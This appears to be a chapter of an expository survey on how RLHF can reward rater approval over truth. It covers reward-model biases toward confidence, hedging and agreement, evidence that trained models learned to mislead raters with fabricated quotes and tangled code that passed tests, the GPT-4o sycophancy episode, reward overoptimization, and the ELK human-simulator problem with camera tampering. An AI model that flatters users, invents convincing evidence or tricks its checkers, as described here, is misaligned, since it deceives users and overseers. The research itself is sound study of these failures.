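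It is less clear whether the raters fell short of the warrant available to them. Their instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they could often have found the evidence. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Some of the errors they missed reflect the limits of rater warrant if the task realistically allowed only three minutes, but not if raters could have taken longer and hurried to earn more. Either way, assertive wording gave them no evidence that an answer was right.

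In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters to mark errors and another to score overall quality from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did, so a reward model fitted to such scores would learn only a weak penalty for being wrong.

Asking separate questions doesn't entirely solve this. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions were to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A bad impression of the whole answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts. The same can happen when a form asks about truth and tone separately, so a developer should include a few matched answers among the items that raters see.

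### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward model can learn the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of answers from RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The researchers drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3, so the scores gave no information about whether an answer was right. They tested two systems in detail: a conventional reward model and a language model trained with a direct preference method, which can also score answers.

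They compared answers in four ways:

1. The chosen answer against the rejected one, with no confidence scores.
2. The chosen answer with low confidence against the rejected one with high confidence.
3. The chosen answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.
4. The rejected answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.

Without confidence scores, both systems usually ranked the chosen answer first. Giving the rejected answer the higher score made it win substantially more often. When the two answers were identical, both systems consistently favoured the one with the higher score, whether the text came from a chosen or a rejected answer. These identical pairs are the clearest evidence because only the scores could have caused the difference. Stated confidence can be useful evidence when its source has a good record, but these scores were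 random.

To repair the reward model, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned it to score chosen answers higher when they stated high confidence, and rejected answers higher when they stated low confidence. Afterwards, the model favoured low confidence on rejected answers, and it was about as good as before at telling chosen answers from rejected ones when neither stated any confidence.

The repair needs no gold labels, which makes it less expensive but limits what it can achieve. It aligns stated confidence with rater approval, so confidence will follow truth only where approval already does. If the raters chose 1847 because of the misprint, for example, the repair would teach the reward model to score "1847, confidence 9" above "1847, confidence 2".

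### How a hedge affects the score

People more often express doubt in words than in numbers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared the same answer introduced by "The answer is" and by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They tested five reward models, including an older one based on the language model DeBERTa and one that led the public ranking on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark than the original RewardBench.

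For a reward model that is competent at the task, they expected this order, from highest score to lowest:

1. Correct and flat
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and flat

This ranking puts every correct answer above every wrong one, so its standard is truth. A rater without a source couldn't produce it, because they could justify only ranking hedged answers above unhedged ones, regardless of which were correct. That is why Fein and colleagues apply the ranking only to a reward model that can do the task.

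The reward models departed from this order in two ways. First, a correct answer outscored an unhedged wrong one less often when the correct answer was hedged. The rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest of the newer models. Second, in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a wrong answer usually scored higher without a hedge than with one.

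#### The repair and its side effects

A reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and unhedged answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to hedging. They removed the part of each answer's representation that lay along this direction and calculated the score from the rest, which doesn't require retraining the model.

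After the repair, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared. Across the five reward models, the remaining effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The table gives more detail for the top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on exam questions from MMLU.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct answer beats flat wrong answer | 46.3% | 73.0% |
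| Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Flat correct answer beats hedged correct answer, on questions the reward model gets right | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| Flat correct answer beats hedged correct answer, on questions the reward model gets wrong | 98.6% | 33.7% |

Here, a reward model gets a question right if it scores the correct answer highest when no answer contains a hedge. Before the repair, the reward model almost always ranked flat answers first, so its treatment of hedges gave hardly any information. Afterwards, it favoured flat answers on questions it got right and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. This is closer to what warrant requires, except that the preference depends on the reward model's own reliability instead of the rater's evidence. The same pattern appeared in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on school mathematics, where two reward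 models still slightly or moderately favoured flat answers on questions they got wrong.

Training against the repaired model could encourage needless hedges. On questions the reward model gets right, an unhedged correct answer should score above a hedged one, but the repaired model ranks them this way only about two-thirds of the time. On these exam questions, a hedged wrong answer also still scores below an unhedged wrong answer slightly more than half the time.

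Fein and colleagues repeated the experiment with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model got the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently because the directions in that model contained useful information as well as bias. Removing only half of the component along these directions left the second model's correlation unchanged, so the amount removed has to be tuned for each reward model.

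Attempts to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, as older reward models often do. Developers trained the newer models on data curated to prevent this, and some of these models now penalise length. One ranked correct answers to mathematics problems above wrong ones 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose.

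### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first checked whether the preference data rewarded agreement with the user. They used 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. For each comparison, GPT-4 judged which answer showed more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the held-out comparisons, roughly the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

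No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, without gold labels. If a false answer fooled both the raters and GPT-4, its win would count as a reward for truth.

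*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits the question with three datasets, including Anthropic's, and separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. It finds that preferred answers are somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but that the difference is often largest where agreement is appropriate. When a user gives the right year, the model should agree, and a rater who rewards that agreement may be rewarding truth. We therefore can't infer much about sycophancy from the average bonus for agreement without checking whether the users were right.

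Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They then repeated this, but the conversation that the reward model scored now included a request for truthful answers. The answers selected with the request were more truthful. Since the reward model's parameters were the same both times, it must have contained information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

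In another experiment, the researchers paired answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written answers that endorsed it. Both people and reward models tended to favour the truthful answers, but they chose the convincing sycophantic ones in what the researchers called a "non-negligible" share of cases.

The newer reward models still have this problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The user's wrong answer then scored highest on 24% to 63% of these questions, depending on the reward model. Relying on a user's opinion can be reasonable for a rater who knows nothing about the subject, but it is harder to justify here because each reward model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion.

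Removing a single direction worked for hedging but not for agreement. It reduced agreement with wrong suggestions only by making something else worse, such as by also reducing agreement with right ones. The researchers conclude that the reward models' representation of agreement overlaps with useful signals about quality. A developer who knows which suggestions are false can measure the problem with matched prompts, but can't yet fix it by removing a single direction.

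### Why a good benchmark score can mislead

Developers usually judge a reward model by its preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A model can do well on this measure and still fail every case where the truth differs from what raters can justify. As Leng and colleagues point out, chosen and rejected answers in typical datasets differ a lot in length, tone and correctness, so a reward model can often pick the winner without relying on factual correctness.

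Suppose a developer tests a reward model on 1,000 factual comparisons and knows the truth in each. The raters' encyclopedia is wrong on 30 of them, and the reward model always follows the encyclopedia. Its accuracy is 97%, although it gets all 30 of those comparisons wrong. If the developer used the raters' labels as the answer key instead, its accuracy would be 100%.

An overall score can reveal little about a bias. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2, both before and after the repair that almost eliminated the average penalty for hedged correct answers. The top five models on the benchmark's public ranking were within about 5 percentage points of each other. A developer choosing between the original and repaired versions by their average score would have had no reason to prefer the repaired ones.

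RewardBench 2 scores factuality separately, and that score is more relevant here than the overall average across chat, reasoning and safety. But it still measures agreement with labels that someone assigned using the evidence they had. In a small example of this difficulty, Hosking and colleagues' raters marked factual errors in 8.3% of the reference answers that came with the datasets, a higher rate than for any of the four language models. Either those references contained a fair number of errors or the raters saw errors that weren't there, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

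The tests of hedging and agreement have a related limit. They compare correct answers with wrong ones on questions where a well-informed rater would probably agree with the answer key, as in the first column of the invented bridge table. They can show that a cue outweighs correctness, but to separate truth from what raters can justify, they would also need questions where the raters' evidence pointed to the wrong answer.

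Errors in the answer key can put the worse reward model ahead. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about bridges, and 40 of its gold labels are wrong because its makers took them from the misprinted encyclopedia. A reward model that always prefers the true answer would score 96%, while one that shares the encyclopedia's mistakes would score 100%. A common check covers only the questions on which a model and the answer key disagree. The second reward model would have no such questions, so the developer also has to check a sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree against the town records.

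## Testing the trained model: approval against correctness

A reward model's flaws reach users only through the model it trains. A model trained briefly might never learn to exploit a flaw, while one trained for longer might exploit a flaw that tests of the reward model missed. Developers therefore also need to test the trained model, by measuring how often raters accept its answers and how often those answers are right.

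### The before-and-after test

The developer keeps a copy of the language model from just before the reward stage, then gives that copy and the trained model the same questions. The questions need gold labels and shouldn't appear in the training data. Raters judge whether each answer is correct, using the sources and time the rating task allows. They shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and no rater should judge both answers to the same question, because the first might help them assess the second.

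Approval here is the share of answers that raters accept as correct, and correctness is the share that match the gold labels. It is a warning sign if approval rises without a matching rise in correctness, though this can have a harmless cause. Suppose a developer asks the model 200 questions about bridges, and half of the answers are right both before and after training.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
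|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 55% |
| After training, first case | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 65% |
| After training, second case | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% |

In the first case, raters have become better at recognising right answers, perhaps because the model explains them more clearly. In the second, the model's wrong answers have become more convincing. Approval rises by 10 points in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer also needs the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. It stays at 40% in the first case and rises to 60% in the second.

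Evaluators also need to sort wrong answers by whether the raters' source supports them. In the Aldermoor case, the misprint could explain a rise in accepted answers of 1847, but no source supports 1862, so a rise in accepted answers of 1862 would suggest that the model's wording persuaded the raters.

### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers really want, which in this experiment is a correct answer according to gold labels. The human reward is the verdict of a rater with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for the human reward, and the model is trained to maximise it.

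Training can increase the training reward without increasing the oracle reward. The human reward won't necessarily rise with the training reward, because the model never interacts with the raters directly, and a trick that works on a reward model may look absurd to a person.

The first task was reading comprehension. The model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the right answers. The raters also had the passage, but they had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary speed.

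In the second task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34. Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a task-specific reward, fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They trained another with a general reward, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

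The starting models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python well. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False positive rate |
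|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on sudden changes in trained behaviour, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

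The approval gains are less certain than the false positive rates. With 250 questions, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 9 points between two approval rates near 50%, if we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, so the 6-point gain alone is weak evidence. The researchers calculated false positive rates from the roughly 100 questions per setting that both versions of the model got wrong. With that many questions, chance could produce a gap of about 13 points, but the gap on the reading questions was 24 points.

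The raters got worse at judging the trained model's work even though they put in as much effort. On reading questions they used the full three minutes for both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters were affected, with between 71% and 90% making more errors on the trained model, depending on the setting.

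Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the oracle reward and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while the false positive rate increased far less than with the other rewards. Only the reward changed, so the result indicates that an imperfect reward, and not reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers so convincing.

### How the answers changed

Before training, the reading model often argued for one option and finished by defending the other, or invented a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. The trained model still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted its argument. In one case, the model was asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. It chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up passages about billions of dollars in economic benefits. A rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics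 as the reason.

The trained model also selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, and its reasoning errors became harder to spot. Raters more often accepted its wrong answers with complete confidence.

In programming, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that do one job) and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, a program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure let the rater find the mistake.

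As in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, some raters may have had too little time to find the errors, and others may have overlooked evidence available to them. A developer could distinguish these causes by giving a second group of raters the same answers and an hour for each answer.

### What a higher false positive rate means

The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% doesn't tell a developer how far to trust an accepted answer. That also depends on how many answers are right and how many right answers raters accept. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters accept, and f the false positive rate. Then:

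share of accepted answers that are right = ca / (ca + (1 − c)f)

Suppose that half of 1,000 answers are right and that raters accept 90% of the right ones, or 450. These assumptions are illustrative and don't come from the experiment. At the lower false positive rate, raters also accept 205 wrong answers, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. At the higher rate, they accept about 326 wrong answers, so 58% of the accepted answers are right.

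The loss of reliability is smaller when the model is usually right. The table keeps the assumption that raters accept 90% of right answers.

| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, at a 41.0% false positive rate | At a 65.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 69% | 58% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% |

The 90% is probably too high for this task. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of reading answers, which is worse than chance, and their false positive rate was 65.1%. If half the answers were right, these rates imply that raters accepted only about 48% of right answers, down from about 55% before training. On those figures, an accepted answer had a 57% chance of being right before training and a 42% chance afterwards.

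This estimate is rough because the false positive rates come from a subset of the questions. The scoring also counted "not sure" as a rejection, so in some of the errors on right answers, the rater was only unsure. Still, the estimate suggests that raters may have become more likely to approve a wrong reading answer than a right one.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that the reward models scored answers about a passage without seeing the passage. Such a reward model can tell whether an argument sounds good, but can't check it against the passage.

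The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model in training saw only the start. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 88% did not. When they repeated the training, the model settled on giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. Because it had no way to find the right answer, the model could increase its reward only by arguing better.

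They then retrained with the general reward after making three changes. Both the reward model and the model being trained received the whole passage. The newer Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, replaced Llama 2, which couldn't process texts that long. New instructions told the model being trained to reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

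To see what the passage contributed, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the passage. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or its instructions must have contributed to the decline. This counts against their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the original behaviour. A reward that rises while accuracy stays flat would still be a warning sign.

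In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately gave the reward model limited information because real raters can't check long articles in a few minutes. They add that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that they never rewarded deception as such. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper doesn't mention these features and presents its training as standard practice. They also point out that the earlier studies which inspired the design gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

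The critics' argument is stronger for the reading task. The reward model didn't have the passage, so it couldn't look up a quotation as a rater can even in three minutes, and its reward was poorer than the raters' own judgement. The human results are still informative because the trained models misled raters who did have the passage. The results show that this can happen when the reward can't depend on the evidence, but they don't measure how large the effect is when it can.

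The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, and they didn't rerun the experiment.

Their rerun also used no human raters, so we don't know whether the improved model's remaining errors were more convincing than before. Even if they were, users might be better off. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers before and after, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) rises from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of accepted answers that are right would then rise from 68% to 78%.

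We can't tell from either experiment how well raters would judge answers from the models of 2025 and 2026. Those models answer many more questions correctly, but their mistakes may be much harder for raters to detect.

### How far to optimise

Both experiments compared a model at the start of training with one at the end. The stages in between also matter, because a developer can stop training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the whole course of training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

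Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. During this optimisation, the gold model's scores for the language models' answers rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

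They measured optimisation strength by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score follows the curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues based the formula on experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

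Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slower decline, in which the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made no measurable difference to the best score at a given distance. It worked much like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

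If the smaller reward model were the gold one plus ordinary random noise, the gold score would grow more slowly than expected but never fall. The decline therefore suggests that optimisation finds answers the smaller model specifically overrates.

The gold reward model learned from raters' preferences, so this curve shows a stand-in for their approval peaking and falling, not truth. The experiment measures how a copy of that approval diverges from the original. If the raters rely on the encyclopedia with the Aldermoor misprint, a developer who stops exactly at the peak will still have a model that outputs 1847. Correctness could peak earlier or later than approval does.

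*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. They tested the role of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted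 closely.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 12%. Allowing more drift than the data can support brings no further benefit and risks a decline. The model assumes that comparisons are noisy but not misleading, so it doesn't cover cases where raters share a mistake.

### Evidence from products and current models

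In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. Lambert cites a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", to which the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

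This is close to the warning sign in a real product, since approval looked good while the answers got worse. But it isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish correctness before and after. The rewards also came from users rating replies to their own messages, and a user who has just called himself a prophet, for example, isn't a neutral judge of the reply. Chandna and colleagues stress that training on such ratings differs from training on the judgements of hired raters.

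*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of training because it compares models before and after RLHF. Its "bullshit index" is high when a model's statements have little connection to the probabilities it assigns them. The index rose after RLHF, which supports DeVilling's concern about indifference to truth. But the index measures whether a model's statements follow its own estimates rather than whether they are true, so a model with poor estimates could have a low index and still be wrong.

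Other studies look only at finished models. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and a version missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

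Most unhedged answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but a user could learn little from the hedges because most wrong answers were worded just like most correct ones. When the question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise nearly always answered as if nothing were missing.

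We can't tell from these results whether approval training removed the hedges. The study didn't test the models before that training, and its instructions called for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Pretraining might also be the cause, since hedges are rare in reference works and quiz answers.

The same limit applies to *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024). It used political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated, and compared how assertive a model's explanations sounded with how certain the model was internally. The two were only weakly related, and the model often sounded far too assertive when its certainty was low. This is a danger to users, whatever the cause.

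### When approval training improves accuracy

Approval training has also made models more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3.

The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval training, because InstructGPT had also learned from example answers that people wrote. In OpenAI's published figures, a model trained only on those examples invented facts less often than the final model, so the reward stage seems to have undone part of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, however, the examples alone brought no improvement, and the gain appeared only after the reward stage.

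Chandna and colleagues' rerun is newer evidence of improvement. It is also better controlled, because accuracy rose during the reward stage itself. The experiment was small and used a single reading task, but it showed that a reward model fitted to people's preferences can push a language model towards right answers when the language model has the text it needs.

To help explain these differences, suppose raters accept 90% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one then raises a model's chance of acceptance by 49 points. Arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as the trained reading model did raises it by only 24 points, to 65%. Training should therefore favour finding the right answer when the model can work it out. If information is missing or the problem is too hard, the model can gain only by being more persuasive.

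Once raters accept 65% of wrong answers, a right answer is only 25 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, about half the earlier gap. A model that learns to persuade early in training therefore gains less approval from learning to answer correctly later.

Accuracy should improve on tasks where the model can find the answer and raters can check it quickly and reliably, such as summarizing a short document that the rater has read. Approval is more likely to rise without accuracy when answers are long, raters have little time, or a few easy tests replace a full check. The length of training also matters, so a developer should run the before-and-after test on versions of the model saved at several points in training. If correctness stops improving at the third version while approval keeps rising until the eighth, the developer should release the third.

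## Finding out whether a model learned the facts or the raters' judgement

A model may correctly answer every question its raters can check and still have learned only to give answers they would accept. When the raters are right, a model that learned the facts and one that learned the raters' judgement give the same answers and earn the same reward.

### Why the training data can't separate the two rules

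Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions about when bridges opened, and the raters' encyclopedia gives the right year for all of them. A model that gives the true year and a model that gives the year a reader of the encyclopedia would settle on both match all 1,000 labels. Accuracy, reward and loss depend only on the answers and the labels, so both models get identical scores. Adding 10,000 questions of the same kind, or holding back 200 of the original questions for a final test, wouldn't tell them apart, because the encyclopedia is right about those too.

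Mistakes in the labels make training favour a model that predicts the raters' judgement over one that gives the facts. If the encyclopedia is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 bridges, a model that predicts the raters still matches every label, while one that gives the true year matches only 990. Cleaning the data makes both match every label, so training favours neither.

The two rules give different answers about the Aldermoor bridge, 1874 and 1847. But raters with the misprinted encyclopedia can't use that question to tell which rule a model follows, since they would mark the correct answer, 1874, as the mistake. When the two rules score equally in training, which one the model learns depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn given what it learned in pretraining.

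### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and machines. One model, the predictor, receives camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good.

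To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the forecast footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. A careful rater with only the footage would be justified in accepting the human simulator's answer.

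Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. They rejected a method if they could describe any possible situation, however unlikely, in which it might produce the human simulator. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often it would fail.

One proposed remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred still gets every label right. It would fail only later, when the AI system used a trick based on physics that nobody understands.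 Better raters likewise increase the number of ordinary questions on which the two rules agree, but they don't determine which rule the model learns.

Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's terms to ours. But that mapping grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, finding "the diamond" in it may be more complicated than modelling a person. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, since a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, but they couldn't show that this would be enough.

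They also considered penalising reporters that rely on the forecast footage, which the predictor calculates last. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the thief goes on to take it. A reporter that stops at the earliest point where it can predict people's belief would therefore report that the diamond is safe without using the footage.

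In early 2022, the organisation offered prizes for better ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Prizes generally went to proposals that overcame the counterexamples published so far, and the organisers then described new counterexamples. Most submissions explored approaches the organisers had already considered, but several ideas were new to them.

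Many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers should help because they contain information about what happened. But a dishonest reporter could encode information in its phrasing or in made-up answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

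Another winning proposal, by Sam Marks, penalised abrupt changes in the answers. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until the move happens between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator's answer flips when the move becomes invisible. The organisers replied that small changes in the predictor's own representation might correspond to large changes in the world. If the representation consisted of sentences, for instance, inserting the word "not" would barely alter it but would describe a very different situation.

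### What a faithful translator would translate

One objection to looking for a truthful reporter at all is that we first need a rule for interpreting the predictor's internal states in human terms, and correct answers on the training questions don't determine that rule.

Suppose one internal state is active whenever the diamond is in the room, and another whenever the camera will show a diamond. In every training scenario, both are active or neither is. A reporter could read the second state without error but mistranslate it as "the diamond is in the room". More generally, logic tells us that any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation, so finding one that makes the raters' answers true shows little about whether that interpretation is correct.

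This objection seems right, and Christiano and colleagues largely share it. They call the search for the correct correspondence "ontology identification" and treat it as a central difficulty. The objection adds a reason to study the predictor's internals instead of only judging its answers. In one prize-winning proposal, Abram Demski suggests making the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that changes one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the later calculations, and looking at how the other answers change. If the altered state represents the diamond itself, removing the diamond should affect more than the picture on the screen.

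A correct dictionary for translating the model's internal states still wouldn't guarantee truth. Evans and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means reporting what the model believes, from truthfulness, which means reporting what is true. If pretraining supplied only the misprinted encyclopedia, a perfect translation would still give 1847 for the Aldermoor bridge.

### Whether truth is the easier rule to learn

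Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, at first sight, that training would produce a direct translator, because the predictor has already computed what happened, and reading off the result looks easier than modelling a person's reasoning. Burns and colleagues argue similarly that a language model that can write complicated code should already contain a good representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only need to draw out that knowledge.

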